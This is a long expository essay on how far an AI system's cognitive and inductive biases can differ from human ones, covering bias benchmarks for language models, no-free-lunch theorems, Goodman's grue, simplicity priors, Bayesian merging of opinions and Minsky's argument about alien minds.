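# What limits how far an artificial intelligence's biases can differ from human ones

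## What a bias is and how an artificial one can differ from ours

A bias is a consistent lean in one direction in how a person or a machine learns, judges or chooses. Psychologists have described well over a hundred of them in people. In recent years researchers have run the psychologists' experiments on large language models, the artificial intelligence (AI) programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models' answers showed many of the human patterns and some that people do not seem to have. Four parts of a learning system might explain why an AI's biases resemble ours where they do, and how far they could differ: the data it learns from, the structure of its network, the quantity that training raises or lowers, and a body, which most AI systems lack.

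### Three senses of the word

In machine learning, "bias" is a neutral term. An inductive bias is anything other than the data that makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another. Gordon and DesJardins take the core of this definition from Mitchell (1980) and broaden it. A learner that has seen the numbers 2, 4 and 8 may expect 16, because each number doubles the one before, or 14, because the steps grow by two. Both rules fit the data, so whatever makes the learner prefer doubling is an inductive bias. Without some such preference, it could not choose a prediction.

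A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a stated norm, such as the rules of logic or expected value (the average payoff, weighted by probability). Errors that scatter evenly around the right answer are not biases. A textbook example is anchoring, in which people who have just considered a number give estimates closer to it, even when it is irrelevant to the question.

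A social bias is a systematic difference in how a person or system treats or describes people because of the group they belong to, and it is judged against a norm of fairness. Thorstad (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, points out that most earlier work on biased algorithms used "bias" in this sense. The boundary between social and cognitive bias is loose in practice. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, include stereotyping and favouritism towards one's own group in the same test set as anchoring. In principle the two are distinct, since a forecast about a group may be statistically accurate and still be unfair to the individual it is applied to.

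"Inductive bias" describes how a learner gets from examples to a rule. The other two terms describe judgements and choices, measured against a norm. The same habit can therefore be a useful inductive bias in one setting and a cognitive bias in another. Suppose the true value is 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, and an estimator's own guesses are typically off by 10 points. The question mentions a number, and the estimator always answers halfway between that number and its own guess. If the number comes from an informed colleague who is also typically off by about 10 points, the habit reduces the typical error to about 7. If it comes from a spinning wheel, with every value from 0 to 100 equally likely, the habit raises the typical error to about 16. A learner with few past questions to go on has to assume something about whether numbers in questions are informative. Assuming that they are improves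 its estimates when colleagues supply the numbers, but leads to anchoring when the wheel does.

Not every cognitive bias comes from filling a gap in the evidence like this, and philosophers disagree about how many do. Thomas Kelly, replying to Gabbrielle Johnson in *In Defense of Bias*, argues that many clear cases of bias do not involve underdetermination, where the evidence leaves several conclusions open. Someone who prefers a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate to one with a 10 per cent death rate has no gap to fill, because the two descriptions are equivalent. So a full list of a system's inductive biases would probably not include all its cognitive biases.

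### The norm behind a cognitive bias

According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kelly's book *Bias* defines a bias as a systematic, non-random departure from a genuine norm or, in a neutral sense of the word, from a standard of correctness. A biased referee departs from the norm of impartiality. A coin can be biased in the neutral sense because it departs from the standard set by fair coins, though nobody blames it. In *Comments on Kelly*, Berker (2025) argues against positing this neutral sense. Their dispute is about the everyday word and doesn't affect the technical definition of "inductive bias". But calling something a cognitive bias means little without specifying which norm applies.

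A person is loss-averse when losing something weighs more with them than gaining the same thing. Malberg and colleagues test for this with a choice between a sure gain of *a* and a gamble that pays λ*a* with probability one half and loses *a* otherwise. Their norm is expected value, and they count a system as loss-averse if it consistently takes the sure gain. They set λ above 2 and describe the gamble as more profitable in expectation. But the gamble is worth (λ − 1)*a*/2 on average, which exceeds *a* only when λ is above 3. At λ = 2.5, a system that takes the sure gain is following expected value, but the test would still count its choice as loss aversion.

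Suppose then that λ is 4, so that the gamble is better on average, and that the animal choosing has five units of food in store and starves if the store runs out. The sure option adds five units. The gamble adds twenty or removes five, an average gain of 7.5. Refusing the gamble is a mistake if we count only the average food from this one choice, but it is plainly right if we count survival, since the gamble kills the animal half the time. Refusing can also maximize expected value once the sum includes the animal's future. If V is the food it can expect to gather later, the sure option is worth 10 + V and the gamble is worth half of 25 + V, so the sure option is better whenever V is more than 5. An animal with 500 units in store is in no danger of starving from the gamble, so by refusing it gives up 2.5 units on average and gains nothing.

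Defenders of the label can fairly reply that people turn down favourable bets over pocket money, when no one is close to starving. A habit that was sound under threat becomes a bias when the stakes are trivial. Whether such caution is a bias also depends on who bears the loss. A language model does not starve, so if it answers as cautiously as the hungry animal, the need to survive justifies that caution only when the person or firm it answers for could be ruined.

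Thorstad applies this kind of scrutiny to language models. He starts from bounded rationality, the study of good reasoning under limited time and information, whose defenders suspect psychologists of a "bias bias", a readiness to see error where there is none. He takes three alleged biases in language models (knowledge effects in conditional reasoning, availability bias in extracting drug interactions from data, and anchoring in code generation) and suggests how each could be rational. But he accepts that framing effects in language models are a real and undesirable bias. In a classic experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600, and their preference changes when the outcomes are described as deaths instead of lives saved. Language models showed the same pattern. It violates the very modest norm that the same options should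 get the same choice. Few people reject that norm, so framing is a safer basis than loss aversion for comparing humans and machines.

### Ways of differing

On the same task and measured against the same norm, an artificial system may lack a bias that people have, or its bias may be weaker, stronger or reversed. For example, people tend to move their estimates toward a number they have just read, while a system might move its estimate away from that number. These are differences in size, with absence counted as zero. The system's biases differ in kind when it has one with no counterpart in people.

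Whether an artificial bias differs in kind from human ones depends on how finely one describes the behaviour. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, could decode a message in which every letter had moved 13 places along the alphabet but failed on one with a shift of 12. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, attribute this to the 13-place version being over a hundred times more common in internet text. A person with pencil and paper would find the two about equally tedious. People also do better on familiar tasks, so the pattern is human when described that broadly, but such a large gap in success between two tasks that take the same steps looks foreign.

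Limits on artificial biases also differ in how firm they are. A causal constraint is a feature of how actual systems are built that keeps their biases within some range, and that someone could change. A limit in principle would hold for any intelligent system, however it was built. The human eye, for example, has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves through the retina, because there are no light receptors at that point. People cannot avoid this, but it is not a limit on all eyes, since the octopus has nerve fibres that run behind the retina and no blind spot. Similarly, a finding that every current language model shares some human bias does not establish a limit in principle unless someone gives a reason why no differently built system could lack that bias.

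### Scoring one bias

Malberg and colleagues measure anchoring with pairs of prompts. In one pair, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who has to allocate a budget for promoting a new service package on social media. The control prompt ends with a question about which allocation level the manager chooses, with eleven options from 0 to 100 per cent. The anchored prompt is identical except for an extra question just before that one, about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87 per cent. The model answers the two prompts in separate runs.

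A bias score turns the two answers into a number between −1 and 1:

m = k · (|a₁ − y₁| − |a₂ − y₂|) / max(|a₁ − y₁|, |a₂ − y₂|)

Here a₁ is the control answer and a₂ the anchored answer. The reference points y₁ and y₂ are positions on the answer scale, and k is either 1 or −1 and fixes which direction counts as positive. With both reference points at zero the formula shrinks to the version that Malberg and colleagues use most often:

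m = k · (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

Suppose the model picks 40 per cent in the control and 60 per cent after the anchor. The anchor is high, so k is −1 to make a rise count as positive. The score is −(40 − 60)/60, or about 0.33. A score of zero would mean that the anchor made no difference, and a negative score would mean that the answer moved in the opposite direction.

Scores are comparable only where the settings match, because the choice of reference points can change a score's size and even its sign. With both reference points at 90, the option nearest the anchor, and k = 1, the score measures how much closer to the anchor the answer has moved: (50 − 30)/50, or 0.40. The sign can change with a low anchor. If the prompt mentions 13 per cent and the answer falls from 40 to 20, the short formula with k still at −1 gives −0.5, as though the bias were reversed, while reference points at 10 give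 (30 − 10)/30, or 0.67. The score also depends on the starting level. On the short formula, a rise from 20 to 40 scores 0.5, but a rise from 80 to 100 scores only 0.2.

A single pair of prompts is weak evidence of a bias, so the benchmark has a thousand pairs for each of 30 biases, spread over 200 management scenarios. Averaging the scores reduces noise, but it can also hide opposite effects that cancel. Ignoring the signs before averaging prevents this cancellation, but a large average can then come entirely from noise. A program that picked options at random averaged 0.00 across the benchmark with signs and 0.54 without them, and the latter was higher than the unsigned average of any of the 20 language models.

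Other benchmarks use different measures. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) reports the share of answers in line with a bias, which ranged from 17.8 to 57.3 per cent. Converting these percentages to the scale from −1 to 1 would require the underlying answers.

### Comparing two systems

A system's scores on many biases form a bias vector, v = (v₁, v₂, …, vₘ), with one entry per bias. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) describes each model by a vector of 32 entries, and in a finer version by a vector of 6,000, one for each scenario. Each system is then a point in a space, and the usual measure of how far apart two systems are is the straight-line distance between their points, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries.

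Three of the scores that Malberg and colleagues give for two models of 2024 are enough to show it.

| | Anchoring | Loss aversion | Status-quo bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.62 | −0.43 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.41 | 0.01 | −0.59 |
| Difference | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.16 |

The squares add up to about 0.43, so the distance is 0.66. Nearly all of that distance comes from loss aversion. Humans tend to stay with the current state of affairs, which is called status-quo bias, but both models favour change.

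The distance between two systems' bias scores depends on both the strength and the pattern of their biases. If one system scores 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 and another scores double on each, they lie 0.37 apart, although their patterns are the same. The correlation between the two sets of scores is perfect, so it does not reflect the difference in strength. Anyone who says that two systems have similar biases has to specify whether they mean strength or pattern.

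Chance also adds to the difference between a model's biases and human ones. Itzhak and colleagues repeated the later stage of a model's training three times, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the order of examples and some starting values. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much higher with another. Averaged over the three seeds, the scores correlated with those of the original models at 0.49 in one case and 0.59 in the other. If two systems differ by no more than the spread between seeds, the gap is not evidence of a real difference.

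Malberg and colleagues scored 20 models and the random program, but they report no human scores for comparison. Psychology research gives the direction of each human bias, so a negative score does show a reversal. But that research doesn't include human scores on these particular prompts, so only running the same test on human managers could show whether GPT-4o's anchoring score of 0.60 is stronger or weaker than theirs.

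### What a matching score leaves open

Even if people also scored 0.60 on that test, the causes could be entirely different. A person may anchor because the number brings to mind reasons why it could be right. A language model may reach the same score because it has learned from text in which people's estimates follow the numbers they have just heard, or because any number in a prompt makes nearby numbers more likely in the reply. It may also treat the question about 87 per cent as a hint from someone who knows the budget, like the estimator in the office, in which case it is doubtful that the answer is an error. One way to distinguish between these last two explanations is to tell the model that a die produced the number. The number should then stop influencing the model's estimate if the model had been treating it as a hint, but not if any number in the prompt has this effect.

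Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, considers it unsettled whether language models' biases reflect surface imitation or deeper shifts in probability. He therefore examines the probabilities a model assigns to possible outputs, as well as the answer it chooses, and finds that an anchor shifts the whole distribution. This suggests that the anchor does more than change the choice between two almost equally likely answers. The finding leaves open why the distribution shifts. If the model is imitating human text, training it on different text should remove the bias, but new data will not help if the cause is something that every estimator has to do.

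A low bias score can mean either that a system is free of the bias or that it failed to do the task. The smallest model in Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), had a surprisingly low average bias, but it also failed to choose an option in 33 per cent of the tests.

The tests' largest gap comes from their basis in human biases. Malberg and colleagues began with a published chart of 188 human biases and kept those that writers on management mention most. They dropped three that had no test procedure suited to language models. For social desirability, the wish to look good to others, they removed 17 of the 33 statements in a standard questionnaire because these concerned emotions, thoughts or dealings in the real world. Every dimension of the resulting vector is therefore a human bias, and two systems with the same vector could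 still differ enormously in a bias it doesn't include. McCoy and colleagues object more generally that tests designed for people tend to detect what models share with people and miss what is peculiar to models.

A newer benchmark, *CogBias* (2026), partly addresses this. It includes three families of bias from human psychology and a fourth for biases that arise from how language models are trained. To fill such a family, someone first has to work out which biases the training is likely to produce.

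### How a language model is made, and where to look for its biases

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculations governed by billions of numbers called parameters. Its architecture is the fixed structure of that web, which determines, before any training, what the network can compute easily. Nearly all the models in the studies above are Transformers, a design in which the calculation for each word can draw on the other words in the text. The parameters start out random, and training adjusts them.

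Pretraining is the first and largest phase. The network reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows, so a probability of 0.25 gives a penalty of 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. An algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. The resulting base model continues text well, but it may follow a question with another question, because the training text also contains many lists of questions.

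Fine-tuning turns the base model into a product. Developers train it further on chosen examples of instructions and good replies. Itzhak and colleagues use two such collections, one built from more than a thousand language tasks and the other from conversations between users and assistants. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, people or an automatic check score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This changes the objective from predicting what someone wrote to earning a reward the developer chose.

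To predict biases from this recipe, McCoy and colleagues borrow from the psychologist John Anderson, who argued in 1990 that three factors characterise the problem a cognitive system has to solve: the system's goal, the environment in which it pursues that goal, and the limits on what it can compute. For a language model, they take these to be the training task, the training data and the architecture. The method has a good record in biology. Clark's nutcrackers hide thousands of seeds a year and have to find them again, while scrub jays, their relatives, depend far less on hidden food. One would therefore expect nutcrackers to have better spatial memory, and experiments showed that they do.

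The same factors predict that a system will go wrong where its present use differs from what shaped it. The human taste for fat, for example, suited an environment where fat was scarce, and back pain is partly due to a spine that evolved for walking on four legs. For language models, McCoy and colleagues analyse only next-word prediction, not fine-tuning, because pretraining lasts much longer and they conjecture that it therefore does more to shape the model's basic nature. This is a starting assumption, and enough reinforcement learning could make it false.

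Anderson's list has no separate entry for a body, although McCoy and colleagues count the lack of one among the influences on how language models behave. Embodiment means having a body whose senses, movements and needs shape what is learned, and it affects all three factors. Senses and movement determine which part of the environment reaches the learner, needs such as hunger supply goals, and the brain's reliance on food limits how much computing it can do. A body may matter only through the data and objective it provides, which engineers could supply to a machine without one. Or it may contribute something that data and objectives cannot replace. For the animal with five units of food, a loss could end all its future gathering, and nothing in next-word prediction puts a language model in that position.

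## Why every learner has biases and when evidence removes the differences

In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell concluded that a learner with no inductive bias could only memorise its examples. In his account, a learner starts with a set of possible rules, and each example removes the rules that conflict with it. To be free of bias, the learner has to start with every possible rule and treat all the remaining rules alike.

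Suppose that mushrooms come in four kinds, red or brown and spotted or plain, and that each kind is either poisonous or safe. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules about which kinds are poisonous. A forager learns that red spotted and red plain mushrooms are poisonous and that brown spotted ones are safe. Each fact halves the number of possible rules, so two remain. Under one, only red mushrooms are poisonous. Under the other, every kind is poisonous except brown spotted. The two rules differ only on brown plain mushrooms, which the forager has never seen. Whether the forager guesses "safe" or "poisonous", the guess is right under one rule and wrong under the other. Averaged over the two rules, every forager has a 50 per cent error rate on this kind, including one who tosses a coin.

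More examples do not help with the kinds of mushroom that remain unseen. Twenty yes-or-no features give 1,048,576 kinds. After a learner has seen a million of them, half the rules that fit those examples still give one answer for each of the other 48,576 kinds, and half give the opposite answer. A learner can change its bias as it learns, for example by favouring the sort of rule that worked on earlier problems, but its way of changing is itself a bias.

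Any system that predicts beyond its data has an inductive bias, whether it is a person, a language model or something nobody has built yet. This is a limit in principle, but it does not determine which bias a system has.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

A bias lets a learner choose between rules, but the choice may be bad. Wolpert (1996) showed in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that, loosely speaking, for any two learning algorithms, each has the lower expected error on as many targets as the other. A target is the true rule that the learner is trying to find. This became known as a no-free-lunch theorem because an advantage on some problems always comes with an equal disadvantage on others. The survey *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives the intuition that for every set of true answers on which a classifier does well, there is an inverse set on which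 it does badly.

The theorem's result depends on how it counts errors. It counts them only on inputs outside the training data. If brown plain mushrooms make up one in a hundred of those in the wood, a forager who memorises the other three kinds and guesses at this one is wrong about only one in 200 of all the mushrooms there. The theorem also treats every wrong answer as equally wrong. Under a squared penalty, a forager who answers "poisonous with probability one half" loses 0.25 whether or not the mushroom is poisonous, while a confident answer loses 0 if right and 1 if wrong, which averages 0.5. Wolpert (1995) accepts that some algorithms are better than others under such penalties, even without any assumption about the world, but adds that an algorithm is still only as good on average as a randomised version of itself.

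The most important assumption is that all targets are equally likely. If the colour rule instead holds in nine worlds out of ten, the forager who answers "safe" is right 90 per cent of the time. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that an algorithm's performance in general depends on how well it is aligned with the world. Its expected performance is its average performance over all possible targets, weighted by each target's probability. He uses the assumption of equally likely targets to expose the assumptions behind other methods, and stresses that the theorem isn't a recommendation to believe it.

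Wolpert's main example is cross-validation, a common way of choosing between algorithms. Researchers set aside part of their data, train each algorithm on the rest, and keep the one that best predicts the part they set aside. Anti-cross-validation keeps the worst one. The two methods do equally well when averaged over all targets. Wolpert finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would choose anti-cross-validation, but he points out that nobody has formalised the assumption about the world that would justify preferring cross-validation.

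The theorem makes all biases equally good only on average over all possible worlds. A learner has to deal with just one world, where some biases can work better than others. Mathematically, there is a learner for every possible pattern of answers to unseen cases. But an intelligent system, one that succeeds at many tasks in our world, must have biases that suit those tasks, and so must any other system that succeeds at them. How similar this makes their biases depends on how many different biases would have worked.

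### Green and grue

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example of data that fit two incompatible rules. He invented the word "grue", whose definition depends on a date. If that date is the start of 2100, an object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before then, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is green and therefore also grue, so the rules "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But an emerald first examined in 2101 would be green under the first rule and blue under the second.

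Goodman argued that a preference for simpler rules is not enough to reject "grue", because which rule is simpler depends on the words one starts with. "Grue" seems artificial to us because its definition includes a date. Let "bleen" apply to blue things that someone examines before 2100 and to green things that nobody examines before then. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green": an object is green if someone examines it before 2100 and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen.

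A camera can detect green without a clock, while a detector for grue needs one, which is a good reason to expect animals and machines with similar sensors to favour green. But that reason comes from their sensors, not from the record of emeralds. Goodman preferred "green" because people have long used it in predictions, and a learner with a different history could have other preferences. So the terms in which a learner describes its data also act as an inductive bias, and this bias can differ between learners that have the same data.

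### Simplicity and the actual world

If every target were equally likely, the world would have almost no patterns. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, make this precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. But at most a fraction 2^(1−k) of strings of a given length have a program at least k bits shorter than the string, so fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by 11 bits or more. Drawing targets uniformly therefore almost always produces data that no program can compress much. Goldblum and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than chance on a large enough data set of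 this kind.

Real data sets, unlike random ones, often have labels that can be compressed. A model that predicts the labels well can compress them, because an efficient code uses only −log₂ *p* bits for a label to which the model gave probability *p*. Ten thousand yes-or-no labels take 10,000 bits to write out. If a model gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, they take about 1,520 bits, so the model saves space overall if its own description takes less than 8,480 bits. Goldblum and colleagues did this calculation with trained networks, counting the size of the network and the decoding program. They compressed the labels of two standard image collections and most of their tables of data by far more than chance could explain.

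They also found that neural networks favour simple patterns. They took networks designed for photographs and trained them on tables about airline delays and advertising clicks, rearranged into small images. The networks predicted well, although neighbouring points in these images were unrelated. In another test, they built number sequences from short arithmetic formulas, such as (2 + *i*) × *i*, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probability to sequences that needed longer formulas. Its larger versions gave the simple sequences more probability than its smaller versions did.

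GPT-3 could have learned its preference for simple sequences from its training text. But its predecessor, GPT-2, also favoured them before any training, when its parameters were random. That test used short strings of two symbols, where simplicity amounted to repetition, so it is evidence of only a crude preference. The choice of data is another weakness, because researchers collect data sets they expect to contain a pattern, and such sets probably exaggerate how predictable the world is.

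Wolpert replies to earlier arguments of this type that a world with unequal probabilities does not by itself favour any particular algorithm. Arguments from short programs assume a prior (the probabilities a learner assigns before seeing any data) that favours short programs, and he regards that as entirely consistent with his theorem. He had argued earlier, in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, that using any method that fits its training data already involves an assumption about the physical universe. Compressing past data does not avoid the need for such an assumption, because expecting future data to be compressible too is a further inductive step.

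For comparing minds, whether successful learners share a simplicity prior matters more than whether anyone can justify one. The evidence suggests they share a broad preference for patterns over disorder, but this leaves a lot of room for difference. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, much as the simplicity of "green" depends on one's vocabulary. A program written for one language runs in another if an interpreter comes with it, so complexities in the two languages differ by no more than an interpreter's length. That difference is usually negligible for a data set of billions of bits, but it can reverse which of two short rules, such as "green" and "grue", counts as simpler.

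A shared bias toward simplicity also does not rule out differences on equally simple tasks. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 performed differently on 13-place and 12-place letter shifts, though the two rules are about equally simple.

### How a bias can improve predictions

When data are scarce, a learner may predict better by ignoring some of them. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue that heuristics, rules of thumb that leave out some of the available information, can make judgements more accurate while using less computation and time. Psychologists had usually assumed that such shortcuts sacrifice accuracy to save effort. One heuristic, take-the-best, checks one cue at a time and decides by the first that distinguishes the options. To judge which of two cities is larger, for example, it might check whether each has a university, then whether each has a major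 football team, and stop as soon as the cities differ.

The explanation also uses "bias" in a statistical sense, to mean the gap between the truth and a learner's average prediction over all the samples it might have received. Variance measures how much the learner's predictions differ from one sample to another. According to course notes from the University of Washington, the expected squared error is the sum of the squared bias, the variance and the noise in the outcome, which no learner can remove. Variance shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

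Suppose a coin has a 0.6 chance of heads. One learner always predicts 0.5, another predicts the share of heads it has observed, and a cautious one predicts the average of the two. Their expected squared errors, excluding noise, are as follows.

| Prediction | Squared bias | Variance after 10 tosses | Total after 10 tosses | Total after 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
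| Halfway | 0.0025 | 0.0060 | 0.0085 | 0.0031 |
| Observed share | 0 | 0.0240 | 0.0240 | 0.0024 |

After ten tosses, even the learner that ignores the data and always predicts 0.5 has a smaller error than the one that predicts the observed share of heads. After a hundred tosses, its error is larger. The advantage also depends on the coin. If its chance of heads were 0.9, always predicting 0.5 would give an error of 0.16, against 0.009 for the observed share after ten tosses. Gigerenzer and Brighton therefore study which environments suit which heuristics, and do not claim that ignoring information always helps.

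Fitting a curve to data involves the same trade-off. In a 2008 lecture at the London School of Economics, Gigerenzer used London's temperatures in 2000 as an example. A more flexible curve always fits the recorded temperatures at least as well, but too much flexibility makes it fit random variation on particular days and predict other days less well.

A learner can use a flexible curve and still favour simple ones. Goldblum and colleagues fitted a very flexible curve with a penalty on its more complicated terms. With few data, the penalty kept the curve simple, and it did at least as well as a rigid one. Once there were enough data to outweigh the penalty, it did at least as well as a flexible curve without one. A soft bias like this makes some rules less likely without excluding them, so enough evidence can overcome it. The learner that always predicts 0.5 has a hard bias, so it will still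 predict 0.5 after a million tosses.

### Merging of opinions

Two learners with different soft biases can therefore end up making the same predictions. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about this for Bayesian learners. Such learners start with a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability. They then multiply each hypothesis's probability by the probability it gave to what they observed, and rescale the results to add up to one. Suppose two Bayesian learners receive the same stream of data and agree on which events are possible, though not on how likely they are. Then each is certain from the start that their forecasts will converge as the data accumulate. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, sums this up as agreement among rational agents who are "not too opinionated".

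For example, a learner's beliefs about a coin's chance of heads can take the form of a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, as if it had already seen *a* heads and *b* tails. After *k* heads in *n* further tosses, the learner gives the next toss a probability of heads of (*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). A learner with the prior Beta(1, 1) starts at 0.5, and its estimate moves quickly toward the observed frequency of heads. One with Beta(20, 2) starts at 0.91, as if it had already seen 20 heads in 22 tosses.

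| Tosses | Heads | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(20, 2) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.598 | 0.656 | 0.058 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 0.600 | 0.607 | 0.007 |

The priors stay in the formula, but their effect shrinks as the number of tosses, *n*, grows. If heads keep coming up 60 per cent of the time, the gap is roughly 7/*n* when *n* is large, so bringing it down to 0.001 takes about 7,000 tosses.

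Two learners can more easily agree about the next toss of a coin than about the whole future sequence, and Blackwell and Dubins's theorem concerns the whole sequence. In QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions*, two learners with the priors Beta(1, 8) and Beta(8, 1) watch a coin with a 0.65 chance of heads. After 600 tosses, their predictions for the next one differ by only about 0.01, but their probabilities that the long-run share of heads will lie above a certain value near 0.64 still differ by 0.23.

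The lecture warns that the theorem doesn't cover a coin with a fixed chance of heads, such as 0.65, when the prior is a Beta distribution. A Beta prior spreads its probability over a continuous range, so it assigns zero probability to any exact value. Convergence in this case follows from another result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem.

### Where evidence leaves differences in place

Where the theorem's conditions hold, merging prevents an artificial system's biases from staying far from ours once it has seen enough of the same world. But those conditions exclude many of the cases that matter.

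A learner can never come to believe something to which its prior gives no weight. Suppose one learner is certain that a coin's chance of heads is 0.60, and another is certain that it is 0.61. Both consider every finite run of tosses possible, so no observation will ever refute either of them. But each rules out the long-run share of heads that the other expects, and their predictions for the next toss will always differ by 0.01. Two learners can therefore treat every observation as possible and still never agree. In an artificial system, preferences built into the network can create such exclusions if its structure prevents it from representing a rule at all.

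Two learners can disagree about situations unlike their data even when neither rules out any possibility. Suppose one gives a probability of 0.99 to "all emeralds are green" and 0.01 to "all emeralds are grue" (green if found before 2100 and blue otherwise), and the other reverses these numbers. Both rules predict that every emerald found before 2100 will be green, so even a million green emeralds would not change either learner's probabilities. The learners will agree once they see the first emerald found in 2100. The theorem guarantees that such disagreements end but not how soon, and a person and a machine may have to act in a new situation long before then. It also assumes that both learners receive the same data, whereas a person learns largely from seeing and doing things and a language model mostly from text.

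The theorem does not cover learners that update in other ways. For example, the earlier estimator always answers halfway between its own guess and the number in the question. After a thousand tosses of the coin, its own guess is close to 0.6, but if a wheel then stops at 0.9, it answers about 0.75. A million more tosses would not remove this error, because the anchoring happens after the learning. Evidence about the wheel could remove it, but only if the estimator can learn how much weight to give such numbers. Neither people nor neural networks are exact Bayesian learners. Both also have limited time and computation, so even a learner with a suitable prior may fall short of the conclusions its evidence supports.

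People and machines can agree completely about the facts and still make different choices. Suppose two agents have watched the coin for long enough to agree that heads has a probability of 0.6. Someone offers them a bet that wins 10 pounds on heads and loses 10 on tails. An agent that follows expected value accepts, because the bet is worth 2 pounds on average. An agent that gives losses twice the weight of gains refuses, because 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 is −2. If it refused because of a mistaken belief, such as that losing 10 pounds would mean ruin, evidence could correct that belief. But if it simply minds losses more, watching more tosses won't change its choice, because the two agents already agree on the probability.

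## Must any mind share some human biases?

Every learner needs an inductive bias, but two learners can succeed with different ones. Three arguments bear on whether all minds must share some biases with people. The first is that all problem solvers face the same scarcities and so arrive at similar ideas. The second is that human ways of thinking come from limits that machines can escape. The third is that we could not recognise a creature as having beliefs unless we found most of them true.

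### Shared scarcity

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1985) argued that people could converse with intelligent aliens if the aliens were willing, because both sides would think in similar ways. All problem solvers have limited time, space and materials, he argued, so they have to represent the world economically, in terms of objects, causes and goals. He also argued that a mind that develops by searching through possible ideas finds the simplest ones first. Few simple ideas serve any given purpose, so separate searches should turn up many of the same ones. If the argument holds for aliens, it should also hold for machines that find their ideas by searching.

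To support the premise about economical representation, Minsky points out that a scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) subsets of features. A mind that stored only whole scenes would therefore almost never encounter the same one twice, and could learn nothing from experience. Dividing scenes into objects lets it recognize parts it has seen before.

Minsky's evidence about simple ideas comes from an experiment with Turing machines, minimal computers that follow a short list of rules. He and his student Daniel Bobrow ran the first few thousand of them. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly lengthened a string of symbols by one, which is a form of counting. He concluded that a search through simple processes will find arithmetic itself, not just something like it. Small changes to arithmetic also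 have large consequences. For example, if 139 and 145 were the same number, 6 would be zero and 4 plus 5 would be 3.

One of Minsky's other examples comes closer than arithmetic to what psychologists call a bias. Whenever something changes, people look for a cause, whether or not there is one. English speakers even give rain a subject, as in "it will rain." Minsky thinks this habit is the best way evolution has found to make animals search for connections that help them predict and control events. If he is right, other minds should also tend to see causes where there are none.

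Every problem solver faces some scarcity, but the amounts differ enormously, and a limit that dominates one mind's thinking may hardly affect another's. The premise about representation is less certain. Minsky expects any intelligent alien to break hard problems into easier ones because no other method is comparably powerful, but he sees no way to prove that all problem solvers must do so.

Whether different searches find the same ideas first depends on the notation they use. Minsky listed his machines in order of how many rules they needed in Turing's format, and another format could put a different operation near the front of the list, just as a different vocabulary makes "grue" simpler than "green". Whether an alternative to ordinary arithmetic is useful also depends on the task. Minsky calls number systems in which 139 equals 145 useless for keeping track of real things. But these systems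 work like a six-hour clock, and people keep track of real hours with an ordinary clock, on which 13 equals 1.

Two minds can share an idea, such as that of a cause, and still use it differently. If an animal hears a rustle in the grass, and running away does it 1 unit of harm while staying when there is a predator does it 100, it should run whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 per cent. If predators cause 2 per cent of rustles, there will be no predator 49 of every 50 times it runs. A security system for which a missed intruder is only ten times as bad as a false alarm should ignore a rustle with the same 2 per cent chance of being an intruder, so it would not share the animal's tendency to false alarms.

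Minsky calls his arguments very weak. He says they may hold only for early stages of mental evolution, when beings are still concerned with survival, communication and control of the physical world. He also says they must fail for complicated ideas, which can vary in many ways. A machine need not pass through such early stages, since its designers can power and protect it. His arguments make it likely that other minds would share our arithmetic, and fairly likely that they would have some notion of objects and causes, but give little reason to expect them to share our errors.

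### Limits that machines can escape

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, also starts from limited resources but expects machines to differ from us. He argues that three limits give human intelligence its character: people have little time to learn, only one brain to compute with, and no direct way to copy what is in one brain into another. Machines may face any or none of these limits.

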